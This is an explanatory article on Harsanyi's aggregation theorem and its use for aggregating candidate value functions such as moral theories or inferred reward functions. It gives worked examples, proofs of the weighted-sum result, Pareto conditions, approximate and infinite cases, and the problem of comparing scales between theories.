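# Harsanyi's aggregation theorem applied to sets of candidate value functions

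## Expected utility, Pareto dominance and candidate value functions

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is a result in decision theory and welfare economics about an agent that ranks options by several utility functions at once. The economist John Harsanyi published it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). In his setting, each utility function belonged to one member of a society, and the agent was an observer judging which options were best for the society as a whole. If the individuals and the observer all maximize expected utility, and the observer agrees with the individuals whenever they are unanimous, then the observer must maximize a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

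Harsanyi wanted a foundation for utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) point out in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that earlier utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick took the summing for granted. Harsanyi derived it from assumptions about rational choice and respect for unanimity. The economist Amartya Sen doubted that the result had much to do with utilitarianism, and Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) reconstruct the dispute in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*.

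Some uses of the theorem don't depend on how that dispute ends, because its proof doesn't require the utility functions to belong to people.

### Where a set of candidates comes from

A candidate value function is a utility function that might be the right one for an agent to serve. The utility functions of the individuals in Harsanyi's theorem form one set of candidates. *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) lists other cases: the European Union deciding for its member states, a person deciding for their future selves, and an AI agent acting in the interest of a group of humans.

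Sometimes the candidate value functions come from one person's uncertainty about what matters. Hänni and Popper (2023), in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, give the example of someone deciding whether to eat meat. The meal is worth 10 units to the eater and −100 to the animal. Its total value is −90 under a moral theory that counts animals as much as humans, and 10 under a theory that counts only humans. Abstaining has value 0 under both. Here the two theories are the candidates. A similar problem arises when a researcher tries to infer a driver's reward function (a numerical score for outcomes) from a record of the driver's choices. Usually several reward functions fit the record equally well but differ in situations that the record doesn't contain.

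Hänni warns that it is far from obvious how, or whether, the theorem applies to some of these cases. For example, deontology, the family of moral theories built on duties and prohibitions, may not correspond to any well-behaved ranking of the ways the world could go.

The reason for respecting unanimity also depends on where the candidates come from. Harsanyi's reason was individualism. He held that social judgments should rest on how things go for individuals, not on "the separate interests of a superindividual state or of impersonal cultural values". An agent that is unsure which candidate is right has a more direct reason. If every candidate ranks one option above another, choosing the lower one is a mistake whichever candidate is right. This argument assumes that the right value function is among the candidates. If it isn't, their agreement is only weak evidence that the higher-ranked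 option is better.

### Lotteries and the four axioms

Agents usually choose actions rather than outcomes, and each action could lead to any of several outcomes. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 50 percent chance of one and a 50 percent chance of another, with probabilities that everyone accepts. Economists call this risk and reserve "uncertainty" for cases without given probabilities. *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato 2018) illustrates the contrast with roulette and horse racing. Harsanyi's theorem applies to cases like roulette, but it runs into serious trouble in cases like horse racing, where people bet on their own differing beliefs.

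In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that expected utility can describe a ranking of lotteries exactly when the ranking satisfies four axioms.

*Completeness* requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other. The agent may be indifferent between them, but may not leave them unranked.

*Transitivity* means that if the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then it ranks X at least as high as Z.

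*Continuity* requires that if Y lies between X and Z in the ranking, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y. This excludes anything so valuable that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, describe a person who cares about fame and love, and about money only as a tiebreaker. She values any chance of more fame above any sum of money, so no mixture can balance the two. Her preferences also violate completeness, because she finds fame and love only roughly comparable. She prefers two units of either to one unit of the other, but has no ranking between one unit of fame and one unit of love.

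*Independence* requires that if X ranks above Y, then a coin flip between X and Z ranks above a coin flip between Y and Z, for any Z. The rationale is that the choice between X and Y makes no difference if the coin lands on Z, and otherwise the agent does better with X.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a ranking meets all four conditions, there is a utility function u such that one lottery ranks at least as high as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as great. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. An agent with such a ranking is an expected-utility agent. As Hänni notes, this is a fact only about the agent's choices. The agent need not calculate anything, or even have a concept of utility.

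Not everyone accepts the axioms for an agent that decides on behalf of others. Suppose an observer judges two outcomes equally good, one favoring Ann and the other favoring Bob. The independence axiom implies that flipping a coin between them is no better than picking the one that favors Ann. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin flip is better, because it gives Bob a fair chance.

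### Why the zero point and the unit are arbitrary

Suppose there are four outcomes, the status quo S and three alternatives A, B and C. Candidate 1 ranks A first, followed by C, S and B. We can set the utility of A to 1 and the utility of B to 0. By continuity, some lottery between A and B ranks equally with C. If that lottery gives a 4/7 chance of A, then C has utility 4/7. Similarly, if S ranks equally with a lottery that gives a 2/7 chance of A and otherwise B, then S has utility 2/7.

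Gustafsson and Kowalczyk build utilities this way, with bananas and coconuts as the endpoints, and show why expected values then match the ranking. Replacing each outcome in a lottery with its equivalent chance of A reduces the lottery to a single overall chance of A. For example, a coin flip between C and S gives a chance of ½ × 4/7 + ½ × 2/7 = 3/7. This chance is the lottery's expected utility, so a lottery with a higher expected utility gives a higher chance of the best outcome.

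The endpoints 1 and 0 were chosen for convenience. If we multiply all four numbers by 14 and subtract 4, A, C, S and B have the values 10, 4, 0 and −4. Every comparison between outcomes or between lotteries stays the same, because each expected value is also multiplied by 14 and reduced by 4. In general, we can replace u with a·u + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number. This is called a positive affine transformation, and no other replacement preserves the expected-utility form. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, with a different zero and a different size of degree.

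So the 0 for the status quo doesn't mean that S contains no well-being, and the 10 for A doesn't make A two and a half times as good as C. But ratios of differences are meaningful. On every permissible scale, the difference in value between A and S is two and a half times the difference between C and S. This is equivalent to saying that candidate 1 assigns C the same value as a lottery with a 40 percent chance of A and a 60 percent chance of S. Mongin and Pivato stress that the axioms alone justify interpreting such a ratio only in terms of attitudes to risk. Whether it also measures how much more satisfying A is than C is a further question.

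Each candidate's scale can be changed separately, and two candidates' rankings don't determine how a unit on one scale compares with a unit on the other. Nascimento (2025) shows in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that, in a weighted sum, stretching a candidate's scale by some factor and dividing its weight by the same factor doesn't change the agent's ranking.

### Which options Pareto dominance ranks

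Candidate 2 is the mirror image of candidate 1, with B at the top and A at the bottom. With both scales set to zero at the status quo, the values are these:

| Outcome | u1 | u2 |
|---|---|---|
| S (status quo) | 0 | 0 |
| A | 10 | −4 |
| B | −4 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

One option Pareto-dominates another if its value is no lower under any candidate and higher under at least one. C dominates S because its value is higher under both candidates. Dominance leaves the other five pairs of the four outcomes unranked. Moving from S to A raises u1 by 10 but lowers u2 by 4, and moving from A to C lowers u1 by 6 but raises u2 by 8. The same holds for B with u1 and u2 exchanged. Between A and B, u1 is higher at A and u2 is higher at B.

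Leaving A and C unranked is different from calling them equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly improved version of A, worth (10.1, −3.9), would have to be better than C. But candidate 1 still assigns the improved version a higher value than C, and candidate 2 still assigns it a lower one, so it and C are also unranked.

Lotteries add comparisons that the table doesn't show. A coin flip between A and B has expected values (3, 3). It dominates S, although neither A nor B does, and C dominates it. A lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise has expected values (14p − 4, 10 − 14p), which dominate S for every p from 2/7 to 5/7. These results don't depend on the choice of units, because dominance never compares one candidate's numbers with another's.

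### The Pareto conditions

While dominance is a relation between options, the Pareto conditions are requirements on the agent's own ranking of them, and they vary in strength. The names below follow the economist John Weymark, whose results Pivato condenses into a single theorem in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*.

| Condition | When the candidates | the agent must |
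|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | all rate X and Y equal | be indifferent |
| Weak Pareto | all rate X higher | rank X higher |
| Semistrong Pareto | all rate X at least as high | rank X at least as high |
| Strong Pareto | all rate X at least as high, and at least one rates it higher | rank X higher (and obey Pareto indifference) |

Strong Pareto implies the other three, and semistrong Pareto implies Pareto indifference. An agent can satisfy either weak Pareto or Pareto indifference without satisfying the other.

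An agent with the utility function −(u1 + u2) satisfies Pareto indifference, because it rates two options equal whenever both candidates do. Yet it ranks S above C, although both candidates rank C above S. Pareto indifference still constrains the agent. A coin flip between A and B is worth (3, 3), and so is a lottery with a 75 percent chance of C and a 25 percent chance of S. The agent must therefore be indifferent between these two lotteries, even though they have no outcome in common. Harsanyi used Pareto indifference in 1955, and according to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, he suggested in a footnote adding a strong version.

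An agent that is indifferent between all options satisfies semistrong Pareto but fails weak Pareto, because it does not even rank C above S. An agent that adopts u1 satisfies both conditions but fails strong Pareto. It is indifferent between C, worth (4, 4), and a lottery that gives A with probability 4/7 and B otherwise, worth (4, 2), although C is better according to candidate 2 and equally good according to candidate 1.

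*A note on affine aggregation* (De Meyer and Mongin, 1995) gives two further cases. In the first, one candidate is indifferent between all options, and the agent exactly reverses the other candidate's ranking. The agent satisfies Pareto indifference, and it satisfies weak Pareto trivially because the candidates never both rank one option above another. It violates semistrong and strong Pareto. In the second case, the two candidates are exact opposites along one dimension, and the agent cares only about a second dimension, to which both candidates are indifferent. Weak Pareto again holds trivially, but the agent violates Pareto indifference. To exclude such cases from results that rest on weak Pareto, De Meyer and Mongin add a condition of minimum agreement, which requires at least one pair of options that every candidate strictly ranks the same way. In the running example, C and S are such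 a pair.

### What unanimity leaves open

De Meyer and Mongin's proof also shows why the source of the candidates doesn't matter mathematically. It assumes that the functions have a convex joint range, but they need not be utilities. The range is convex if, whenever we plot two options by the values that the agent's function and the candidates' functions give them, every point on the straight line between the two also belongs to some option. Lotteries guarantee this, since a mixture of two options has expected values in between. The functions may then stand for citizens, moral theories or reward functions, and De Meyer and Mongin apply the same propositions to combining several probability measures into one.

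If each pair of outcomes is considered separately, an agent that must never go against all of its candidates at once may rank almost any pair in the example either way, since the candidates agree only on ranking C over S. Hänni and Popper make the general point that when the candidates disagree about a single choice, either answer is permissible, and that the constraint applies across choices, which must be consistent with one another.

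Suppose a cautious agent ranks the status quo S above A, because A is bad according to candidate 2, and above B, because B is bad according to candidate 1. If the agent satisfies the four axioms, it must also rank S above a coin flip between A and B. But the coin flip has higher expected value than S under both candidates, so this ranking violates unanimity. An expected-utility agent that respects unanimity can therefore rank S above A or above B, but not both.

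## Why respecting every candidate forces a weighted sum

The cautious agent goes wrong because its rankings of A and B commit it to a ranking of the coin flip between them. Harsanyi's theorem applies the same reasoning to every outcome and every lottery. Once the agent has assigned utilities to a few outcomes, the axioms and respect for unanimity determine its utilities for all the others.

Suppose that the candidate value functions u1, …, un and the agent's utility function U all have the expected-utility form, and that the agent satisfies Pareto indifference. Then there are numbers w1, …, wn and b such that, for every outcome x,

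U(x) = w1·u1(x) + … + wn·un(x) + b.

The same formula gives the agent's expected utility for a lottery if we replace the values on the right with expected values. The weights w1, …, wn are the same for every outcome. The constant b doesn't affect the ranking.

### The proof

Each lottery L has a list of expected values under the candidates, v(L) = (u1(L), …, un(L)). In the running example, the lists are (0, 0) for S, (10, −4) for A, (−4, 10) for B and (4, 4) for C. Mixing two lotteries mixes their lists in the same proportions, so the coin flip between A and B has the list (3, 3), halfway between the lists of A and B. On a graph with u1 on one axis and u2 on the other, the lists of all the lotteries fill a four-sided figure with corners at S, A, C and B.

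By Pareto indifference, the agent's utility depends on this list alone, so we can write U(L) = F(v(L)) for some function F.

Take any two lists x and y, and lotteries L and M with those lists. A lottery that gives L with probability p and M otherwise has the list px + (1 − p)y. Because the agent maximizes expected utility, its utility for this lottery is pU(L) + (1 − p)U(M). So F(px + (1 − p)y) = pF(x) + (1 − p)F(y).

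A function with this property on a convex set must be affine, meaning it is a weighted sum of the numbers in the list plus a constant. Mongin relies on this fact repeatedly in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (1994), and the running example shows why it holds. Suppose the agent assigns utility 0 to S, 8 to A and 1 to B. If F is affine, its constant is 0 and its weights satisfy 10w1 − 4w2 = 8 and −4w1 + 10w2 = 1, so w1 = 1 and w2 = ½. The weighted sum with these weights gives the agent's utility for every lottery over S, A and B, because both it and F preserve mixtures.

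That leaves C, whose list lies outside the triangle formed by the other three. No lottery over S, A and B has the list (4, 4). But the agent must rate a 75 percent chance of C, with S otherwise, equal to the coin flip between A and B, since both have the list (3, 3):

¾U(C) + ¼U(S) = ½U(A) + ½U(B).

The agent was free to choose its utilities for S, A and B, but those choices determine U(C). They make the right side 4.5, so U(C) must be 6. The formula gives the same answer, since 1 × 4 + ½ × 4 = 6.

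This method works for any number of candidates. We pick enough reference outcomes that every other outcome's list is a combination of their lists, with coefficients that add up to 1. Some coefficients may be negative, as in C = ⅔A + ⅔B − ⅓S. If we move the negative terms to the other side and divide by the sum of the coefficients on either side, we get two lotteries with the same list, and Pareto indifference applies to them.

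Hänni gives a short proof for finitely many outcomes, based on shifts of probability and inspired by a proof that the economist Peter Hammond published in 1992. For example, a lottery might give each of the four outcomes a 25 percent chance. Taking 15 percentage points from C and 5 from S, and adding 10 each to A and B, leaves the expected value at 2.5 under both candidates, so the agent must be indifferent to the shift too. For the general case, Hänni splits the agent's utility function into a weighted sum of the candidates, a constant, and a remainder at right angles to every candidate and to the constant. The remainder can be read as a list of changes in probability, and every candidate is indifferent to that shift. Unless the remainder is zero, the agent gains from the shift, which violates Pareto indifference.

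Gustafsson and Kowalczyk quote the philosopher John Broome's remark that the additive structure "arises from the mathematics, in a not very intuitive fashion". The blog post *Harsanyi's trick* describes a 1960 theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu that also produces a sum, but it assumes separability, meaning that if two states differ only in some components, their ranking doesn't depend on the components they share. A sum is an unsurprising result of that assumption. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't assume separability and gets the sum from lotteries instead. The agent's utility and the candidates' values all change in proportion to probabilities, so a graph of the agent's utility against the candidates' values can't curve.

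### Why an extra concern for equality fails

Many people want the agent to care about how evenly it satisfies the candidates, as well as about the weighted sum. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argues against this for an AI that serves a whole population. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that an AI should pursue what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.) According to the post, an extra term for equality can make the AI choose something that every person opposes.

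In the running example, suppose an agent sets the utility of each outcome to the lower of its two candidate values. S then has utility 0, A and B have −4, and C has 4. The coin flip between A and B has expected utility −4, so the agent prefers the status quo S to the coin flip, although the coin flip's expected value is 3 points higher than S's under both candidates.

The agent could instead compute each lottery's expected value under each candidate and then take the lower number. The coin flip scores 3 and beats S, as unanimity requires. But A and B still score −4 each, so the agent ranks a coin flip between two equally good outcomes above both of them. That violates independence, so the agent no longer maximizes expected utility. Someone who shares Diamond's view that the coin flip is fairer will accept this violation.

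A commenter on the post objected that a possible bad result isn't decisive, because it matters how likely the result is and how bad it would be. The objection is fair up to a point, since the theorem shows only that the agent would make a unanimously opposed choice between some possible lotteries, and it might never face that choice. The post's author replied that it would be tempting to add a special rule telling the AI to take any option that is best for everyone. It is hard to deny that the rule would be an improvement, but an AI that followed it would no longer be an expected-utility agent.

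### Positive, zero and negative weights

Pareto indifference alone allows weights of any sign. With a single candidate, for example, the agent may follow the candidate, ignore it or reverse it. The stronger conditions restrict the signs:

| The agent satisfies | Weights that represent its ranking |
|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | exist, with any sign |
| Semistrong Pareto | exist with none negative |
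| Strong Pareto | exist with all positive |
| Weak Pareto and minimum agreement | exist with none negative and at least one positive |

Comparing two lotteries that only one candidate distinguishes reveals the sign of that candidate's weight. C has the list (4, 4), and a lottery that gives A with probability 4/7 and B otherwise has the list (4, 2). The agent's utility for C minus its utility for the lottery is 2w2. Under semistrong Pareto, the agent must rank C at least as high as the lottery, so w2 can't be negative. Under strong Pareto, it must rank C higher, so w2 must be positive. Exchanging A and B gives the same result for w1.

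Some sets of candidates contain no such pairs, and for these Hänni handles semistrong Pareto with a separation argument. If the agent's utility function is not a weighted sum of the candidates with non-negative weights, plus a constant, then a flat boundary separates it from all the functions that are. The direction perpendicular to the boundary gives a shift of probability that lowers the agent's expected utility but no candidate's, which semistrong Pareto forbids.

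Weak Pareto applies only to strict preferences, so it isn't obvious that it leads to a weighted sum. Weymark studied the effect of replacing Pareto indifference with weak Pareto in *Harsanyi's social aggregation theorem and the weak Pareto principle* (1993). The post on CEV also uses weak Pareto, and derives Pareto indifference from it. Suppose every candidate is indifferent between X and Y but strictly prefers C to S. Then every candidate strictly prefers a mixture of X with a small chance ε of C to a mixture of Y with the same chance of S, so the agent must prefer it too. This holds however small ε is, so by continuity the agent can't rank Y above X. Swapping C and S shows that it can't rank X above Y either, so it must be indifferent.

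If the candidates merely rate X at least as high as Y, the first half of the argument still yields semistrong Pareto. The agent's weights can then be non-negative. They can't all be zero, because the agent must rank C above S.

No such weights produce the cautious agent's ranking. To rank S above both A and B, 4w2 must exceed 10w1 and 4w1 must exceed 10w2, which is possible only if at least one weight is negative.

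### Redundant candidates and the gap in Harsanyi's proof

Suppose we add a third candidate that is the average of the first two, with values 0 for S, 3 for A, 3 for B and 4 for C. An agent with the utility function u1 + u2 can be described with the weights (1, 1, 0), which seem to ignore candidate 3. But the weights (0, 0, 2), (½, ½, 1) and (2, 2, −2) produce exactly the same utilities, so there is no fact about how much weight this agent gives to candidate 3. The agent satisfies strong Pareto, and the theorem guarantees only that at least one set of weights describing it is all positive, while others may include zero or negative weights.

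Even a positive weight can be misleading when the set contains two exactly opposed candidates. If candidate 2 were −u1, an agent that follows candidate 1 in everything would have the utility function u1, which equals 2u1 + 1·(−u1). Both weights are positive, but the agent never follows candidate 2's preferences. Strong Pareto allows this because the two candidates never share a strict preference, and neither has a preference when the other is indifferent.

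The weights are unique, up to multiplying them all by the same positive number, when no candidate is a weighted sum of the others plus a constant. The scale is free because the unit of the agent's own utility is arbitrary. Pivato's equivalent condition, independent prospects, is that for each candidate there are two lotteries that it ranks differently and all the others rank equally. In the original example, C and the lottery worth (4, 2) are such a pair for candidate 2. Once the average is added as a third candidate, no such pair exists for any of them.

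Harsanyi's original proof relied on an unstated assumption of independent prospects, which in effect means that the candidates' values can vary independently of one another. According to d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, he treated it as part of the structure of the problem. The assumption fails when the set includes the average, because the three-number lists then all lie on one plane in three-dimensional space. Zoltan Domotor in 1979 and Kim Border in 1981 showed that the theorem doesn't need the assumption. Border (1985), in *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem*, then gave a straightforward proof using a separating hyperplane, a flat boundary like the one in Hänni's argument.

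According to Mongin, most of the early proofs assumed in some form that certain combinations of values were attainable, but these assumptions also turned out to be unnecessary. Fleurbaey and Mongin credit Harsanyi with stating the theorem and later authors with proving it rigorously. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, list thirteen extensions and variations published between 1979 and 2005.

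The repair matters when the candidates come from uncertainty. A person torn between two moral theories may also take seriously a compromise between them, and among reward functions that fit the same record of behavior, one may similarly be a compromise between others. Harsanyi's theorem still applies to these sets, but the agent's ranking no longer determines a unique set of weights.

### From rankings to choices

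Harsanyi's theorem applies to an agent that ranks all lotteries by expected utility. A closely related theorem starts from a single Pareto-optimal choice, meaning one that no available option dominates, rather than a full ranking. It shows that this choice maximizes some weighted sum of the candidates.

Nisan Stiennon's *A fungibility theorem* (2013) states the result for an agent with several values and credits the idea to an earlier post by Stuart Armstrong. Stiennon objects that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies only to someone who already obeys its axioms. His example is a person who would rather be an astronaut than a mermaid, a dinosaur than an astronaut, and a mermaid than a dinosaur. Every expected-utility ranking goes against at least one of these preferences, so this person has no obvious reason to adopt one.

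His answer begins with a list of things a person might care about, such as their own welfare, their family's welfare and the survival of civilization. He assumes that the person wants more of each in expectation when nothing else is at stake, but assumes nothing about how they trade one off against another. The person chooses a policy for the rest of their life, which gives a distribution over actions for every sequence of observations. If a policy is Pareto-optimal by the values on the list, it maximizes a weighted sum of them, with non-negative weights that are not all zero. So a person whose policy maximizes no such sum could get more of something they value without giving up any of the rest, at least if an optimal policy exists. The ratio of two weights is the rate at which they should trade one value for the other.

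The proof, which Stiennon posted separately as *Proof of fungibility theorem* (2013), is again a separation argument. Each available option is a point whose coordinates are its values. If an option is Pareto-optimal, no available point lies in the region where every value is higher. The available set and this region are both convex, so a flat boundary through the Pareto-optimal point separates them. The weights are the coefficients in the boundary's equation. None is negative, because each value can increase without limit in the region of higher values.

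In the running example, C is Pareto-optimal and maximizes the weighted sum for every ratio w1/w2 between ¾ and 4/3. Above 4/3 the best option is A, and below ¾ it is B. For example, the agent with weights 1 and ½ has a ratio of 2 and ranks A (8) above C (6). A single choice therefore narrows the ratio only to a range, whereas a full ranking of lotteries fixes it exactly.

The theorem can fail if the set of options isn't convex. Suppose the only options are worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), and the agent can't randomize. None dominates another, so all three are Pareto-optimal. But no choice of weights gives the third option the highest score, because it scores 4(w1 + w2), while the better of the other two scores at least 5(w1 + w2). If the agent can flip a coin between the first two, it has an option worth (5, 5), which dominates the third. The third is then no longer Pareto-optimal, and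 the theorem holds again. Stiennon's policies always form a convex set, because "flip a coin today and follow one of these two policies" is also a policy.

Even with a convex set, the weights may not settle which option to choose. A comment on the CEV post describes two agents, one of which gets 1 unit of utility if at least 90 percent of the universe becomes paperclips, and the other if the same share becomes staples. If they fight, each has a 30 percent chance of winning. A coin flip between the two outcomes gives each an expected utility of ½, which is better for both than fighting. But equal weights rank the coin flip the same as either outcome for certain, and unequal weights rank one of the outcomes above it, so no weights rank the coin flip above both, although it seems the fair option.

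### Different menus, different weights

In a comment on Stiennon's post, the computer engineer Wei Dai objected that a decision procedure can always make Pareto-optimal choices without maximizing any single weighted sum, because different sets of options may require different weights. One of his examples was the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the parties' gains over a fallback outcome.

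With a fallback of (0, 0), the Nash solution picks (5, 5) from the menu of all lotteries between (10, 0) and (0, 10), and (10, 5) from the menu of all lotteries between (20, 0) and (0, 10). Both choices are Pareto-optimal, but the first maximizes a weighted sum only if the weights are equal, and the second only if candidate 2 has twice the weight of candidate 1.

A reply in the discussion was that the procedure stops being Pareto-optimal once the agent has probabilities for the menus it will face. If each menu has a 50 percent chance, the Nash solution gives (7.5, 5) on average. Committing in advance to (0, 10) from the first menu and (18, 1) from the second gives (9, 5.5), which is better according to both candidates. Hänni draws the same distinction between a Pareto condition that compares options a pair at a time and a stricter one that we can state when we have a probability distribution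 over future choices.

Wei Dai was not persuaded, because different probabilities for the menus lead to different weights, so no single weighted sum reproduces the procedure. He also pointed out that if we have to work out the bargaining solution to find the weights, an agent that then maximizes the weighted sum only repeats our work. The reply he doubted seems right for an agent that knows how likely its future choices are and can commit to a policy. But an agent without such probabilities can follow Wei Dai's kind of procedure without choosing a dominated option from any menu. Harsanyi's theorem avoids the dispute by assuming that the agent has the same ranking whatever the menu.

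### Infinitely many candidates

Stiennon's and Harsanyi's theorems cover only finite lists of values. But an agent may have infinitely many candidates, for instance if every reward function in a continuous family fits the evidence. Most of the proof still works in that case. The agent's utility still depends only on the candidates' values and preserves mixtures. McCarthy and colleagues confirm that the agent's ranking is still a linear function of these values, but this function need not be a weighted sum.

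For example, let there be one candidate for each whole number. Every candidate assigns 1 to outcome X. For each k, there is an outcome Yk to which the first k candidates assign 1 and the rest assign 0. Suppose the agent's utility for an outcome is the value the candidates eventually settle on as we go down the list, so X is worth 1 and every Yk is worth 0. This agent never goes against unanimity. If its utility were a weighted sum, the first k weights would have to add up to 0 for every k, because Yk is worth 0. Every weight would then be 0, and X couldn't be worth 1. Changing any one candidate's values wouldn't change the agent's utility, so the agent also fails strong Pareto.

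X causes the trouble because it matters to all the candidates at once. McCarthy and colleagues, who study populations rather than theories, show that the formula is again an ordinary sum if each gamble gives only finitely many people any chance of existing. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) instead describes a population with one individual for every number between 0 and 1, and applies Zhou's 1997 generalization of Harsanyi's theorem. The paper notes that the resulting formula differs in important ways from the one it set out to justify. A version without topological assumptions about the set of individuals, and so without a notion of which individuals are close to each other, is even further away.

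### Agents that almost respect unanimity

Nascimento shows that Harsanyi's conclusion holds approximately for agents that meet his assumptions only approximately. Suppose that whenever all the candidates rate X at least as high as Y, the agent's utility for X is at most ε below its utility for Y. Then some weighted sum with non-negative weights, plus a constant, differs from the agent's utility by at most ε/2 for every option. The converse also holds. If the agent satisfies only an approximate version of Pareto indifference, the bound is the same, but the weights may have any sign. Nascimento derives this second result from the first by adding the negative of every candidate to the set. All the candidates in the enlarged set can rate X at least as high as Y only when every original candidate is indifferent between them.

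When there are finitely many outcomes, the bound is exact, so the distance to the nearest weighted sum with non-negative weights is half the largest violation. For example, suppose the agent with utilities of 0 for S, 8 for A, 1 for B and 6 for C has its utility for C lowered to 5. It then values the coin flip between A and B at 4.5 and the lottery with a 75 percent chance of C at 3.75, although both have the list (3, 3), so the violation is 0.75. The nearest weighted sum has weights of 0.875 and 0.375 and a constant of 0.375. It gives 0.375 for S, 7.625 for A, 0.625 for B and 5.375 for C, which differs from each of the agent's utilities by 0.375, half the violation.

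We can also read the result as a limit on the preferences an agent holds independently of its candidates. The post on CEV concedes that a weak preference of the AI's own does no harm when nobody else cares. In Nascimento's terms, the agent's utility is a weighted sum plus an extra term whose highest and lowest values differ by at most ε.

The size of ε matters only relative to the scale of the agent's utilities. Doubling those utilities doubles the violation, while rescaling the candidates has no effect on it. If ε is as large as the difference between the agent's best and worst options, every agent passes the test and the theorem is trivial. The approximate theorem is also weaker for strong Pareto. Nascimento gives an example in which the agent satisfies the obvious approximate version of strong Pareto, yet every weighted sum with only positive weights is more than ε/2 away from the agent's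 utilities. Guaranteeing positive weights requires a stricter condition, which also rules out sequences of options that approach a violation without reaching one.

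## What the weights mean and what fixes them

Harsanyi's theorem guarantees that the agent's ranking has weights but doesn't determine which weights the agent should have. In the running example, any two positive weights satisfy strong Pareto, and the agent chooses A, B or C depending on the ratio of the weights. With equal weights it chooses C.

Equal weights don't mean equal influence either, because each weight depends on the unit of its candidate. Suppose we multiply u1 by 10, so that its values are 100 for A, 40 for C and −40 for B. Candidate 1 still ranks all lotteries as before. But with equal weights, A now scores 96 and C scores 44, so the agent switches from C to A. An instruction to weight the candidates equally therefore has no definite meaning until somebody specifies how their units compare.

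### Credence times scale

An agent that is unsure which candidate is right might use its credences as weights, where a credence is the probability it assigns to a candidate being right. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, A scores 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 4 = 4.4 and C scores 4, so the agent chooses A. This calculation treats a unit of u1 and a unit of u2 as the same amount of value, and nothing in the candidates' rankings supports that.

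A second agent has equal credences but thinks that a unit of u1 is worth 1.5 units of u2. After we multiply u1 by 1.5, A scores 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 4 = 5.5 and C scores 5. All of this agent's scores are 1.25 times the first agent's, so the two agents rank every lottery the same way. We can learn from their choices only that candidate 1 has 1.5 times the weight of candidate 2. Each weight is a credence multiplied by a scale. Riedener (2021), in *Uncertain Values*, describes the difficulty as telling apart a theory with a low probability and inflated values from one with a high probability and deflated values.

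Differences in scale can outweigh large differences in credence. An agent that is 90 percent sure of candidate 2 still chooses A if it treats one unit of u1 as worth more than 12 units of u2.

### Reading the scale off the agent's ranking

In Riedener's example, Raphael has one pill, which can relieve either Martha's mild headache or the much greater pain of a donkey called Baldwin. Helping Martha is better according to a moral theory that favors humans, and helping Baldwin is better according to one that doesn't. If Raphael is unsure which theory is true, what he should do depends a lot on whether the difference between the two acts is larger on one theory than on the other. Several philosophers doubt that such comparisons make sense. John Broome considers one theory that values total well-being and another that values average well-being, and he likens combining them to averaging a distance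 and a speed.

Riedener instead assumes that there are facts about which options are better in light of the agent's uncertainty, and uses them to define the comparisons. In his framework, an option is a probability distribution over pairs of a theory and an outcome. Each theory's ranking and the overall ranking must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. A version of strong Pareto links the theories' rankings to the overall one. It compares two options only if each theory has the same probability in both, and it ignores theories with a probability of zero.

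Riedener uses these conditions to derive a single function that assigns a value to each outcome under each theory. The function represents every theory's own ranking, and its expected value gives the overall ranking. We can change the zero and the unit of the whole function, but we can't rescale one theory's values alone. Riedener then defines comparisons between theories as comparisons between these values.

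In the running example, moving from C to A gains 6 units of u1 and loses 8 units of u2. Suppose an agent with equal credences is indifferent between A and C. By Riedener's definition, the gain and the loss are then equally large, so a unit of u1 is worth 4/3 units of u2. If the agent is instead indifferent when its credence in candidate 1 is 4/7, the two units are worth the same. The method works only if we already know the credences. Riedener's basic theorem takes them as given, and he uses a later, more complex theorem to separate them from the values.

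The scale must also stay the same at every credence, because the overall ranking covers options that differ in how probable the theories are. Riedener concedes that nobody can face a choice between such options, though he thinks it makes sense to compare them.

The Pareto condition seems easier to defend for theories than for people. Marc Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve object to the version for people, and Riedener illustrates their objection with Antonio and Leonore. Either both get 20 units of good, or a coin flip decides who gets 31 and who gets 10. The coin flip gives each of them 20.5 in expectation, so it is better under the Pareto condition. An egalitarian prefers 20 each, because the coin flip is certain to end in inequality. But if Antonio and Leonore were two moral theories, inequality between them would wrong nobody, and Riedener finds no other convincing reason to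 prefer the equal option.

The theorem excludes some rival rules, such as following whichever theory is most probable. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, C, worth (4, 4), and the lottery worth (4, 2) are equally good under that rule. This violates the Pareto condition, because C is better on the second theory and no worse on the first. Using the less probable theory to break ties satisfies the Pareto condition but violates continuity. The lottery then ranks between C and S, but no mixture of C and S is exactly as good as the lottery, since any chance of S brings the expected value of u1 below 4.

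Andrew Sepielli objected that this kind of definition simply assumes that an agent should maximize expected value. Riedener gives a good reply, that the definition excludes only rules that systematically give one theory more weight than its probability and values warrant. The axioms and the Pareto condition exclude the other rivals to maximizing expected value, and we can argue about those assumptions separately.

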